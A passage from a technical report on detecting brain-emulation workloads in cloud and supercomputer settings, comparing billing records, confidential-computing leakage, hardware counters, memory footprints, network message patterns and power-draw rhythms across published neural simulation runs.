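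Meters further from the chips are easier to install but much less specific. NVIDIA's rack management manual covers readings from the power shelves, which supply electricity to a rack. Facilities also have meters for the whole building, and electricity companies often record consumption every 15 or 30 minutes. Readings that far apart can show when a large job starts and stops, but not the short-term changes in power use while it runs.

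Ansari considers facility power good enough for rough detection of large AI jobs but says it cannot, by itself, distinguish AI training from climate or molecular simulations. Nobody has published a false-positive rate for detection based on facility power. There is no reason to expect this method to single out brain emulations more easily than AI training.

One advantage of measuring the electricity supply is that an outsider can do it without the owner's permission if the electricity company cooperates. Owners may still object. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) warns that power records can expose training schedules and the sizes of AI models, which companies like to keep secret.

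### Billing and customer records

Billing records are the most reliable source for how much computing a customer bought. Providers record the type of machine and the time in use, sometimes to the second. Heim and colleagues judge these entries highly difficult or impossible for customers to alter. For a brain emulation, the amount of memory rented would be especially useful because it limits the size of the model. If a customer has rented 2 terabytes in total, Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000-terabyte human emulation can't be running on those machines.

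Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that cloud providers audit how much computing they supply to certain customers, using this formula:

total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. A hundred chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running for a day at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. If the provider can't measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest assuming a standard value or inferring it from power. A standard value taken from AI training could be badly wrong for a spiking network, which spends much of its time waiting for memory. At 4 per cent utilisation, the same chips billed for the same day would perform a tenth as many operations.

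Customer records are easier to falsify than usage records. A neuroscience institute renting machines with unusually large memories would be an obvious candidate for running emulations. A provider could ask what the machines are for, but a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify, as Heim and Egan (2023) acknowledge in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. Avellar and Grunewald add that a determined customer can set up a front company whose business would justify heavy computing. A customer can also divide work among several providers, none of which sees the total. This works better for separate copies of an emulation than for one large emulation, whose parts would have to exchange spikes over slow connections.

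Physical inspection isn't foolproof either. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. In the alleged scheme, non-working replica servers with copied serial numbers stood in for machines that had already gone to China. An owner hiding an emulation could try something similar.

Providers have little legal reason to build monitoring for emulations. As of July 2026, even US export rules on AI chips did not directly regulate access to the chips through the cloud, although Congress was considering a bill that would allow such regulation.

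### What confidential computing hides

A provider usually divides a physical server into virtual machines with a program called a hypervisor. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on a security technology from the processor maker AMD, explains that an ordinary hypervisor can read and change everything in a tenant's memory. Providers can therefore inspect that memory even if they promise not to.

Under confidential computing, the hardware encrypts the tenant's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. A provider that searched the memory for NEST's code or a table of synapses would find only encrypted data. The hypervisor still schedules the virtual machine and handles its connections to disks and networks.

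GPUs now have this protection too. NVIDIA disables all performance counters on the H100 when its confidential mode is fully on, to prevent their use in side-channel attacks. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) tested how much the host computer could still read. They scanned about 4.2 million positions in an H100's control registers, the small stores that hold a chip's settings and status. Normally about 8 per cent returned a value. In confidential mode only 1,042 positions did, and NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers mean.

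Gu and colleagues found that although commands sent to the GPU were encrypted, the host could still read information about their progress. It could also infer something about the size of some transfers from how long they took. They reported these leaks to NVIDIA and recommended fixes, so a detector that relied on the leaks might stop working after an update.

Physical measurements are a sounder basis for detection. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same AI jobs on the same server with and without confidential computing. Energy use stayed about the same or fell slightly, and usable memory did not change. The provider would also still know how much memory the tenant had rented, how much data went to and from the disks, and how much traffic passed between machines, so a large disk read at the start of a job would remain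 visible.

Tenants may not have to give up much speed for this privacy. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 per cent for well-configured AI systems answering queries, and 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight GPUs. They did not test neural simulations, which may send the GPU many small batches of work. Each batch took about 12 microseconds longer to submit. At ten batches per step and a thousand steps per biological second, the delay would add 0.12 seconds of computing time per biological second. That would slow a real-time emulation by 12 per cent, but one that already took 32 seconds per biological second by only about 0.4 per cent. Programmers can avoid most of the delay by recording a sequence of batches and submitting it as one.

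Confidential computing could help an operator who wants to be open about what it runs. In a process called attestation, the hardware can sign a record of the software a machine loaded at launch. An operator could use this to show that a machine started with a particular version of NEST, without revealing the simulated brain. The record wouldn't show where the wiring came from if the program loaded it later, and a secretive tenant could decline to take part.

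### The options side by side

A provider looking for users who don't care whether they are detected should start with software names, where it has the right to check them. Network and power readings are better for tenants who may be hiding something because they are harder to falsify, even if they identify the job less precisely.

| Where to measure | What the monitor learns | How often, and slowdown | Who controls it | How someone could falsify it | Left under confidential computing |
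|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and files | Simulators, file formats, wiring downloads | Once per job or on a schedule; almost none | Tenant, or staff on a research machine | Rename or rewrite the program | Size and timing of transfers |
| System calls and MPI logs | File access, memory requests, messages | Every event or job totals; negligible for light logs, more for full ones | Whoever runs the operating system | Disable or alter the logger | Nothing, unless the tenant shares it |
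| Processor and GPU counters | Activity, memory use, temperature, reported power | Once a second with no measurable slowdown; detailed profiling is very slow | Provider or tenant, depending on the service | Change the job; an owner can fake readings | Very little from inside the chip |
| Network switches | Volume, timing and destination of traffic | Usually seconds to minutes; none | Provider | Add dummy traffic; an owner can edit records | Volume, timing and destination |
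| Probes on circuit boards | Rapid changes in power | Thousands of times a second; none | Whoever can open the server | Add dummy work; an owner can alter the probe | Everything |
| Rack and building meters | Total power | Seconds to half an hour; none | Provider or electricity company | Run other equipment | Everything |
| Billing and customer records | Hardware, hours, identity, stated purpose | Seconds to months; none | Provider | Use a front company or several providers; hours are hard to fake | Everything |

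## Memory use and arithmetic

A program that simulates a spiking network uses a lot of memory and does very little arithmetic on the data it stores. Hardware readings can reveal both traits, which makes these traits a natural basis for a resource signature. But both depend on the software, the chip and the type of neuron, and many ordinary programs use memory and arithmetic in a similar way.

### One spike's path through memory

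A modern processor can add two numbers in under a nanosecond, but fetching a number from main memory takes about a hundred nanoseconds. To reduce waiting, the chip keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory close to the arithmetic circuits. It also fetches data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes, because programs often need the neighbouring data next. A request for data that isn't in the cache is called a cache miss, and the processor usually has to wait for the data to arrive.

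Spike delivery is close to a worst case for this arrangement. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, trace the problem to the way NEST stores a network. NEST sorts synapses by the neuron that sends the signal, at a few tens of bytes per synapse. The receiving neurons are elsewhere in memory and take up a kilobyte or more each. Every neuron has a ring buffer, a circular table of upcoming time steps where the program adds up incoming signals until they are due. When a spike arrives, the program does the following:

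1. It finds the start of the sender's list of synapses.
2. It reads one synapse, which gives a target neuron, a weight and a delay.
3. It jumps to the target's ring buffer and adds the weight to the slot for the right time step.
4. It returns to the list and repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next synapse.

Reading the list is quick because its entries are next to each other in memory. The ring buffers are scattered, and no ordering could bring them together for every sender, since each neuron receives signals from thousands of others. So the program jumps to a practically random address, does one addition and jumps again. If a slot takes 8 bytes, the chip fetches 64 bytes to use 8.

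Spreading a network over more machines makes this worse. In a companion paper with the same main title, Pronold and colleagues calculate how quickly. Their test network has 125,000 neurons per process and 11,250 incoming synapses per neuron. Each process divides its work among 12 threads, which run in parallel, so each thread looks after about 117 million synapses. If N is the number of neurons in the whole network and S is the number of synapses on one thread, the number of different neurons that send signals to that thread is roughly

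N × (1 − e^(−S/N))

With two processes, the network has 250,000 neurons, and nearly all of them have synapses on any given thread, about 470 per neuron. The program can therefore read about 470 synapses in a row before it has to find another list. With 1,024 processes, the network has 128 million neurons. About 77 million of them have synapses on a given thread, but only 1.5 each on average. The program therefore has to jump to another place in memory for almost every synapse, then jump again to find the target neuron's ring buffer.

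Spiking network simulations combine little computation with frequent, irregular memory access, and engineers have worked on this problem for years without eliminating it. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) still lists it as a major obstacle to faster simulation.

### What the counters show

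A processor running such a program should record many cache misses, heavy memory traffic for the amount of work done, and a low rate of arithmetic. The published measurements support this only indirectly. Pronold and colleagues used a profiler to count instructions and clock ticks, the regular pulses that pace a processor. A processor that takes many ticks per instruction is probably spending much of its time waiting. But they published these counts as changes from an earlier version of their code and didn't report cache misses, so a monitor couldn't take an alarm threshold from their results.

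The results show how much the readings can change while the simulated network stays the same. In small networks, spike delivery originally took 70 to 80 per cent of the simulation time. Reorganising the code halved the number of instructions in this phase and cut total simulation time by up to 40 per cent. Ticks per instruction fell in small networks but rose above the level of the old code beyond about 32 processes, probably because memory access made up more of the remaining work.

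Pronold and colleagues then rewrote the code to handle spikes and synapses in batches and to request some data shortly before using it. On an older Intel processor, this cut simulation time by up to half. On a newer one, requesting ring buffers early made small simulations slower, perhaps because the chip was already fetching the data in time. A detector trained on one version of NEST and one generation of processor could therefore do badly on the next version or generation.

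*Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober and colleagues, 2026) compared NEST 3.5 with NEST 3.8 on a standard test network and found that delivery time had fallen by 45 per cent and total simulation time by 26 per cent. As a simulation is spread over more machines, communication is now a bigger bottleneck relative to delivery than it was in NEST 3.5.

Vogelsang and colleagues also report that simulations on one computer always began with a slow warm-up phase that was absent on another computer with nearly identical hardware. Several researchers took months to trace the difference to a Linux setting that affects where the operating system places data in memory. A detector trained to recognize the start of a simulation on one of these computers might have failed on the other.

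Ordinary telemetry may also miss the low rate of arithmetic. The usual "utilisation" reading on a GPU is the share of time the chip spends running any program, including time spent waiting for memory. A spiking network could show 100 per cent utilisation while leaving nearly all the arithmetic circuits idle. A monitor would need counts of arithmetic operations or memory traffic to detect this.

### The human-scale run in numbers

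The run on the LineShine supercomputer illustrates how little arithmetic a spiking network does. Feng and colleagues report a sustained speed of 24.44 petaflop/s, where a petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on numbers with a fractional part. They used 18,432 nodes, each with a theoretical peak of about 120.6 teraflop/s, so the run reached about 1.1% of the nodes' combined peak of roughly 2,223 petaflop/s.

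- Peak of all the nodes: 18,432 × 0.1206 ≈ 2,223 petaflop/s
- Share of the peak in use: 24.44 ÷ 2,223 ≈ 1.1 per cent

A rough calculation shows why the share is so low. Each node can fetch about 8 terabytes per second from its fastest memory, so a program would have to do about 15 operations per byte fetched to keep the arithmetic circuits busy. Delivering a spike to one synapse takes one addition and might move 32 bytes. Even if the node read memory in perfect order at full speed, it would do only 0.25 trillion of these additions per second, or 0.2 per cent of its peak. Updating the neurons takes more arithmetic per byte, which raises the average.

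Training an AI model is very different because it mostly involves multiplying large, dense tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about two billion operations but only two million input numbers, so the chip can do about a thousand operations for each number it loads. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, its GPUs ran at 38 to 43 per cent of their peak, over thirty times LineShine's share. The two peaks are for different chips and different numerical precision, but the gap is wide enough that it should remain in a fairer comparison. A monitor with access to arithmetic counters could probably tell large-scale AI training from a spiking network on this basis alone.

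Detection probably wouldn't need readings from every node either. Feng and colleagues sustained 0.21 petaflop/s, about 1.2 per cent of peak, when they ran a proportionally smaller network on 144 nodes. The low rate hardly depends on the size of the job, so a sample of nodes should give much the same reading as the whole system.

The amount of memory rented can be a poor guide to the size of a simulated network. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes with 576 gigabytes of memory each, or about 2.65 petabytes in total. That is 26.5 bytes for each of the 100 trillion synapses. This is an upper limit on what the network needed, and perhaps a loose one, because a quarter-size version ran on 576 nodes, an eighth as many. The largest run simulated a network of the same size on four times the minimum number of nodes to go faster, which raised the total memory to 10.6 petabytes. A monitor who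 wants to estimate the size of a network therefore needs to know how much memory is in use, not just how much was rented.

### Fewer stored synapses, different chips

Memory use can also be a misleading measure of a network's size, since a program may not store its synapses at all. CerebroSim can regenerate randomly drawn connections whenever it needs them. Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes with a network covering about 0.78 per cent of the brain. A more compact index of the synapses reduced memory use to 65.0 per cent of the baseline, and regenerating the synapses reduced it to 21.8 per cent. An estimate based on a fixed number of bytes per synapse would have put the same network at about a fifth of its real size.

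Regeneration also changes the arithmetic, because the program has to produce a stream of random numbers. CerebroSim does this with whole-number operations on circuits designed for multiplying matrices. Counters that record only fractional arithmetic would miss this work, and a monitor that treats busy matrix circuits as a sign of AI might misclassify the job. Feng and colleagues say the effect on running time is negligible.

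A copied brain can't use this trick, so too little memory could still rule one out, but the test would be hard to apply. In the LineShine figures, even the smallest allocation for the full network had enough memory to list every connection explicitly, so only a measurement of the memory in use could show that the connections weren't stored.

An emulation that learned would also do more work at each synapse. NEST updates a changing synapse when a spike reaches it. Under a common learning rule, the new weight depends on the time between the sender's spike and the receiver's, and calculating it involves an exponential function. Vogelsang and colleagues found that looking up these exponentials in a prepared table reduced delivery time by about 5 per cent. The program may also have to fetch the receiving neuron's recent spikes, which requires another memory access. Pronold and colleagues left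 learning out of their tests, and Feng and colleagues left it out of the human-scale run, so their figures may understate the arithmetic and memory traffic of an emulation that learns.

Special hardware can remove part of the signature. Schöfmann and colleagues simulated the cortical microcircuit on Graphcore's AI chips at 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this network. Each core on these chips has its own fast memory, which takes the same short time to read in any order. The cores do not rely on layers of cache, so a monitor would have detected no cache misses. The balance of work was still recognisable, because updating the neurons took the smallest share of the time, and moving and delivering spikes took the rest.

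This exception matters mainly for small brains. Schöfmann and colleagues needed at least four chips to hold the microcircuit's 300 million synapses. At the same density, a fly brain might fit on one chip, but the 26 billion synapses of the simulated mouse cortex would need about 350, and a human-scale network with 100 trillion synapses would need about 1.3 million.

### Neurons with branches

All the networks so far in this section model each neuron as a single point. An emulation might have to model each neuron's branches and ion channels, which takes far more arithmetic. In their paper on CORTEX, a simulator for the Fugaku supercomputer, Lyu, Sato and colleagues (2024) note that programs with such detailed neurons scale better over many processors because they do more calculation for each message they send. They chose simple neurons for their tests because these are harder to run efficiently.

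Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples from oranges*, found that detailed neurons don't necessarily make a simulation compute-bound, so a faster processor may not speed it up. They built mathematical models of how three published networks use a computer. One network had point neurons with simple synapses, another had point neurons with more complex synapses, and the third had branching neurons with complex synapses. The type of synapse had more effect than the branches on how a simulation uses up the available memory bandwidth.

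In the simplest network, a spike adds a fixed amount of current to its target, so most of the work comes when spikes arrive, and the program spends much of its time waiting for scattered data. A complex synapse opens a channel whose effect depends on the target's voltage, so the program has more values to update at every time step, whether or not any neuron has fired. Cremonesi and Schürmann expect the speed of networks with these synapses to depend more on how much data the machine can move per second than on how long each read takes. A counter should therefore show heavier and steadier memory traffic.

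They also warn that changes in firing rate can significantly alter the profile, so the same simulated brain might produce different readings as its activity changes. Their analysis leaves out learning. For all three networks, they predict that memory bandwidth and communication delays between machines will become severe bottlenecks as the number of neurons grows.

Memory use also depends on the simulator. NEURON, the usual program for simulating branching neurons, has a faster engine called CoreNEURON. According to *CoreNEURON* (2019), this engine stores values of the same kind next to each other, so the processor can read them in order, whereas NEURON's layout makes it skip through memory. CoreNEURON's copy of a model also takes only about a seventh to a quarter as much memory as NEURON's. The compute-intensive models in the paper's benchmarks gain the most from the new engine. Switching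 to CoreNEURON could therefore reduce a job's memory use by a factor of several without changing the simulated tissue.

The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku is the best large-scale test of this. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s for it on 145,728 nodes. Lyu and colleagues put the peak of a Fugaku node at 3.072 teraflop/s for double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. If that is the right peak to use, the simulation reached about 1.6 per cent of the nodes' combined peak.

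| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Human-scale network on LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Branching, about 9 million | Points, 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 100 trillion |
| Sustained speed | 7.31 petaflop/s (estimate) | 24.44 petaflop/s |
| Share of peak | About 1.6% | About 1.1% |
| Operations per second for each synapse | About 280,000 | About 240 |

The mouse simulation did more than a thousand times as much arithmetic per synapse, though this comparison is rough because the two simulations probably ran at different speeds relative to biological time. Despite this difference, their shares of peak performance are so close that a monitor couldn't use them to tell simple neurons from detailed ones. A monitor could instead divide the rate of arithmetic by the memory in use, but that would work only if the memory readings were a decent guide to the number of synapses.

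A low share of peak performance may be a fairly robust clue, since two very different brain models, on different machines, both stayed below 2 per cent. Two examples don't establish a rule, however, and a smaller model with detailed neurons and well-organised memory might reach a much higher share.

### Programs that look similar

A low rate of arithmetic separates spiking networks from AI training, but it leaves many other programs under suspicion.

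Graph analytics is probably among the closest matches to brain emulation. A graph is a set of items joined by links, such as bank accounts joined by payments. A program that traces suspicious payments jumps from record to record and does little computation at each one. A neural network is also a graph. Pronold and colleagues compare spike delivery with graph processing and with databases that keep all their records in memory, because all three make frequent, unpredictable memory requests. Many graph programs finish once they have an answer, while an emulation would repeat the same cycle for as long as it ran. A service that constantly checks new payments would be harder to distinguish from an emulation.

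Engineering programs, such as those that model bridges or electrical circuits, often multiply sparse matrices (tables made up mostly of zeros) by lists of numbers repeatedly. Lyu and colleagues show that a table of synapses can also take the form of a sparse matrix, with a column for each sending neuron and a row for each receiving neuron. An engineering program usually works through the whole table on every pass, but a spiking network uses only the columns of neurons that have fired recently, so its memory traffic should rise and fall with the simulated activity.

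Particle codes simulate interacting atoms, stars or grains of sand. Like spiking network simulations, they advance in small time steps and exchange data between processors. Lyu and colleagues contrast brain simulation with molecular dynamics, which calculates the motion of atoms, because only a few synapses are active in each step. Atoms also interact mostly with their neighbours, so programmers can store nearby atoms together and make better use of the cache. This is harder with neurons because they have long-range connections. A particle code should therefore do more arithmetic per byte than a brain simulation, though a badly written one might not.

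Recommender systems choose the products or videos that a website shows its users. They can hold enormous tables with a row of numbers for every user and item. Each request looks up a few scattered rows and combines them, much as an emulation adds synaptic weights to scattered ring buffers. The system then usually passes the result through a small, dense neural network, which does more arithmetic. The recommender's workload also tends to follow its users' waking hours, and there is no particular reason to expect that of an emulation.

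Running a chatbot can also use little of a chip's arithmetic capacity, even though training one uses a great deal. To generate one word for one user, the chip has to read all the weights of a typical language model and do about two operations with each. Operators usually serve many users at once so that the chip does more operations for each weight it reads. When there are few users, arithmetic can fall to a few per cent of the chip's peak rate or less. But the chip reads the weights in order, so memory traffic stays close to the maximum, whereas a chip running a spiking network with scattered reads may spend much of its time waiting for data.

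No published study seems to compare counter readings from a neural simulator with those from all these lookalikes on the same machine. The experiment would be fairly easy, because NEST is free and standard benchmarks exist for several of the other workloads. Until someone runs it, the differences above are reasonable but untested expectations. A monitor could safely use memory and arithmetic readings to rule out a job that is obviously doing dense matrix work, but it would need other evidence to identify a job as a brain simulation.

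### How much memory each brain would need

Size is most useful for large brains. In networks that store their connections, the synapses usually take up most of the memory, so a rough estimate needs only two numbers:

memory = number of connections × bytes per connection

Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 8 bytes per synapse, but existing software tends to use more. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, fitted 2.53 billion synapses on each GPU of an Italian supercomputer. Each GPU has 64 gigabytes of memory, so each synapse took at most about 25 bytes, including its share of everything else in memory.

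| Brain | Connections | At 8 bytes each | At 25 bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain and nerve cord, as in Ye's model | 25.6 million | 0.2 gigabytes | 0.64 gigabytes |
| Mouse cortex, as simulated on Fugaku | 26 billion | 208 gigabytes | 650 gigabytes |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues' count | 100 trillion | 800 terabytes | 2,500 terabytes |
| Human brain, Lyu and colleagues' count | 160 trillion | 1,280 terabytes | 4,000 terabytes |
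| Human brain, Sandberg and Bostrom's count | 1,000 trillion | 8,000 terabytes | 25,000 terabytes |

Neurons modelled as single points add little memory. At a kilobyte each, 86 billion of them take 86 terabytes, a few per cent of the smallest estimate for the human brain at 25 bytes per synapse. Neurons modelled with branches need more. If each neuron in the mouse cortex had 300 compartments, each storing 20 values of 8 bytes, the neurons would add about 430 gigabytes.

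Estimates of the memory needed to emulate a human brain vary widely, because the highest synapse count is ten times the lowest and the choice of storage format adds another factor of three. This uncertainty makes little difference to detection, since even the lowest estimate is far more than an ordinary cloud job uses. Golosio and colleagues calculate that all 3,456 GPU nodes of their supercomputer could hold about 10 per cent of the connections in the human cortex. They expect the newer JUPITER machine to handle a network with about as many neurons and synapses as the whole human cortex, storing every synapse individually. A human brain emulation would need a machine of roughly that class, and its memory use would be conspicuous.

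A mouse cortex would be much easier to overlook. Its synapses should need 650 gigabytes, an unremarkable amount of memory for a company that serves large language models, since a model with a trillion weights takes a terabyte at one byte per weight. The memory allocated to a job may also not indicate the size of the brain. The nodes that ran the mouse cortex on Fugaku had about 4,700 terabytes of memory, thousands of times more than the synapses should have needed, because the team wanted the processors for speed. Someone who looked only at the allocation would have thought the job big enough for a human brain.

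Memory use does not help detect an emulation of a fly's brain, because the brain's connections fit in less than a gigabyte, which is less than many people's web browsers use.

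## Message traffic, timing and power draw

A job that uses as much memory as a brain emulation could be doing almost anything. The simulation cycle is more distinctive because it requires processors to exchange spikes hundreds or thousands of times per second of biological time. Whether the cycle is visible in a provider's network and power readings depends mostly on how fast the simulation runs, but also on choices programmers make to save time.

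### Ways of exchanging spikes

Suppose a simulation runs as eight processes, and a neuron on the first process has targets on the second and the fifth. Its spike can reach them in several ways.

- Gather-to-all: every process sends its full list of spikes to all the others. Seven processes receive the spike and five of them discard it.
- All-to-all: the first process packs a separate buffer for each of the other seven and puts the spike in only two of them. NEST works this way.
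- Targeted exchange: the first process sends a message to the second and the fifth, and nothing to the rest. Pastorelli, Capone and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling of a large-scale simulation*, describe a simulator that does this.

In the gather-to-all and all-to-all schemes, every process takes part in every exchange, even when hardly any neurons have fired. Targeted exchange produces patchier traffic that follows the simulated network's wiring. Golosio and colleagues let users of their GPU simulator choose the scheme, and recommend direct messages between pairs of processes for networks with an uneven structure.

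The number of bytes sent doesn't always track the number of spikes. Vogelsang and colleagues explain that NEST normally reuses the buffer size from the previous exchange, because the spike count changes slowly. If the spikes don't fit, NEST enlarges the buffer and repeats the exchange. When activity falls far enough, it shrinks the buffer but leaves some spare room. The traffic should therefore follow the simulated activity in steps, and a sudden burst of firing might appear as an extra exchange.

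### Small messages and many destinations

Feng and colleagues published message statistics for the human-scale run on LineShine. The run used 18,432 nodes with 16 processes each, or 294,912 in total.

| | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message size (bytes) | 357 | 0 | 53,320 |
| Destinations per process | 18,984 | 224 | 91,856 |
| Signal delay (time steps) | 75.7 | 1 | 354 |

On average, each process had spikes to send to about 6 per cent of the others. In programs that simulate physical space, such as weather models, each process mostly exchanges data with a few neighbours, so this many destinations would be unusual. Some physics programs also have many destinations, though, because they regularly reshuffle data among all their processes.

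These figures describe messages as the simulator creates them, not as a network switch would record them. Network links work best with packets of 4 to 8 kilobytes. Feng and colleagues calculate that if a link needs 8-kilobyte packets to reach full speed, 357-byte messages would use only about 4.4 per cent of its capacity. CerebroSim therefore combines messages heading the same way and passes them from process to process until they arrive. This method made the whole application 59 to 262 per cent faster than gather-to-all did. Because messages are combined, a monitor searching for 357-byte packets would probably miss the run that produced that figure.

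Simpler simulators produce a clearer traffic pattern. *The brain on low power architectures* (Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues, 2018) reports an average packet size of about 40 bytes when each processor core simulated one column of roughly a thousand neurons. Spreading the same network over more cores produced more, smaller packets.

Training an AI model produces very different traffic. In the most common arrangement, each GPU calculates how every weight in the model should change, and the GPUs then average their results. These proposed changes, called gradients, take up about as much space as the weights. A model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each has 16 gigabytes of gradients to average at every training step.

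The cortical microcircuit produces about 247,000 spikes per biological second, or 25 in each 0.1-millisecond time step. At 8 bytes per spike, that is 200 bytes per exchange. In *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density*, Kurth, Senk and colleagues (2021) ran this network on two machines in 0.53 seconds per biological second. At that speed, the spikes would total less than 4 megabytes per second, about 0.03 per cent of the capacity of their 100-gigabit link. The exchanges are therefore tiny but extremely frequent. Large training jobs can also pass intermediate results between GPUs many times per step, so a monitor would need to measure both volume and frequency.

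The destinations of messages might also be informative. Golosio and colleagues simulated 32 vision-related areas of the macaque cortex with one area per GPU, each GPU in a separate machine, and sent spikes directly between pairs of processes. The traffic between machines should then roughly follow the connections between brain areas, so a provider could in principle compare its switch records with a published wiring diagram of the macaque cortex. Nobody appears to have tried this. At best, it would identify a kind of brain, since traffic between 32 areas can't distinguish one macaque from another. It would also fail with NEST's usual arrangement, which assigns neurons to processes in turn and so spreads every area across all the processes.

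### The rhythm of the exchanges

A simulation's exchanges should recur at a rate that depends on only two numbers:

time between exchanges = exchange interval × real-time factor

The exchange interval is the biological time that the processors simulate between spike exchanges. In a standard simulator, it can be no longer than the minimum delay. Kurth and colleagues give the microcircuit's minimum delay as 0.1 milliseconds, while Pastorelli and colleagues used an exchange interval of 1 millisecond.

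If a simulation exchanges messages every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time and runs 32 times slower than real time, the exchanges are 3.2 milliseconds apart, or about 310 per second. At Kurth and colleagues' real-time factor of 0.53, they are 0.053 milliseconds apart, or about 19,000 per second.

| Real-time factor | Cycles per second at a 0.1 ms interval | Cycles per second at a 1 ms interval |
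|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 19,000 | 1,900 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 15 | 670 | 67 |
| 32 | 310 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 |

Golosio and colleagues reached roughly the factor of 15 with the macaque model. A simulation with the shorter interval would have to run 10,000 times slower than real time to produce a rhythm of one cycle per second.

A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to follow a rhythm. Common GPU telemetry takes one reading per second, so it could follow the cycle only if the simulation ran about 20,000 times slower than real time, or 2,000 times slower with the longer interval. Facility meters take readings even less often. A circuit board probe that takes a few thousand readings per second could follow 310 cycles per second but not 19,000, which would require at least 38,000 readings per second. Packet timestamps or a full log of MPI calls could be precise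 enough to follow either rate, but the running totals that switches usually keep could not.

Some simulations run far slower than real time. The largest network in Ammendola and colleagues' breakdown of running time had 2.9 million neurons and took 15,182 seconds to simulate 18 seconds of activity, a real-time factor of about 840. Pastorelli and colleagues used the same simulator with 1 millisecond of simulated time between exchanges. If Ammendola and colleagues did too, their exchanges were about 0.84 seconds apart, and a meter would have had to take a reading only every 0.4 seconds. A user with a small budget who accepts slow runs could therefore produce a rhythm that fairly ordinary equipment can detect.

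An emulation that controls a robot or talks to people would have to keep pace with the outside world. Its average real-time factor would be 1, so a monitor who guessed the exchange interval would know the frequency in advance. Senk and colleagues describe a simulation of the microcircuit that ran for 12 hours on SpiNNaker, a special-purpose machine built at the University of Manchester, and computed every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds. On ordinary servers the cycles would probably be less regular, because each one lasts until the slowest process finishes.

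A rhythm in the network traffic might not produce a matching rhythm in the power readings. Processes waiting for a message often check for it continuously, which keeps the processor busy, and the components of a power supply smooth out rapid changes. The microcircuit measurements were too coarse to show whether such a rhythm was present. Kurth and colleagues read their power meter once per second, so each reading averaged over thousands of cycles, and the SpiNNaker meter recorded only the total energy at the start and end of a run.

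### How faster software blurs the rhythm

Waiting for messages wastes time, so programmers try to send them while the processors are calculating. This spreads the traffic over the cycle and leaves fewer pauses for a monitor to find.

CerebroSim does this by taking advantage of long delays. It first sends the spikes that other processes need in the current step, then uses spare network capacity to send spikes that aren't needed until later. The average delay is almost 76 steps, so it can send most spikes at almost any convenient time. Some spikes have a delay of only one step, so the processes must still stay roughly synchronized, and the traffic probably still has a faint rhythm.

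Spreading a network over too many nodes may bring the pauses back. When Feng and colleagues ran half of the human-scale network on all 18,432 nodes, each node had too little calculation to keep it busy during communication, and efficiency fell to 71 per cent.

*OACM* (Feng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, describes a method that doesn't depend on the minimum delay. Processes run for a window of several steps without waiting for each other, and all synchronise only at the end of it. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state and recalculates what they did. If this shows that a neuron shouldn't have fired, the program sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the earlier message. A ten-step window would reduce 310 synchronisations per second to 31, and the messages in between would follow no fixed timetable.

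On up to 174 nodes, this made simulations of a marmoset brain model up to 1.4 times as fast as with the original CORTEX simulator. A provider can't treat a blurred rhythm as evidence that a tenant is hiding something, since the tenant may just be running efficient software. But simulators that wait at every exchange are still common because they are much easier to write and modify.

Programmers can also drop the fixed clock and use an event-driven simulator, which updates a neuron's state only when a spike arrives. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues note in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons* that this approach is harder to program and suits fewer types of neuron. It also doesn't always remove the rhythm. Pastorelli and colleagues update their neurons this way, but their processes still exchange messages every millisecond of biological time.

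### Power from start to finish

Senk and colleagues divide a run of the microcircuit benchmark into phases that match its power trace. The machine starts at idle power. During construction, the program creates the neurons and connections. The network then settles into its normal activity during a short warm-up. After that, power stays fairly level until the simulation ends.

Construction can take longer than the simulation. Schöfmann and colleagues spent about 130 seconds building the table that directs spikes to their targets on Graphcore chips, then simulated 15 minutes of biological time in about 40 seconds. They can save the table and reuse it in later runs. Construction time also depends heavily on the software. Golosio and colleagues cut construction of the macaque model from 686 seconds to 56 by moving the work onto the GPUs, without changing the model.

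A copied brain would have to load its wiring instead of generating it, so its construction phase might be a long period of disk reading with relatively little processor activity.

The warm-up is easy to miss. Senk and colleagues recommend discarding the first half-second of biological time, which lasts 16 seconds at a real-time factor of 32 but only about a quarter of a second at 0.53. Early versions of the benchmark started many neurons above their firing threshold, which caused a burst of spikes in the first step. Better starting values removed the burst and presumably any jump in power that came with it.

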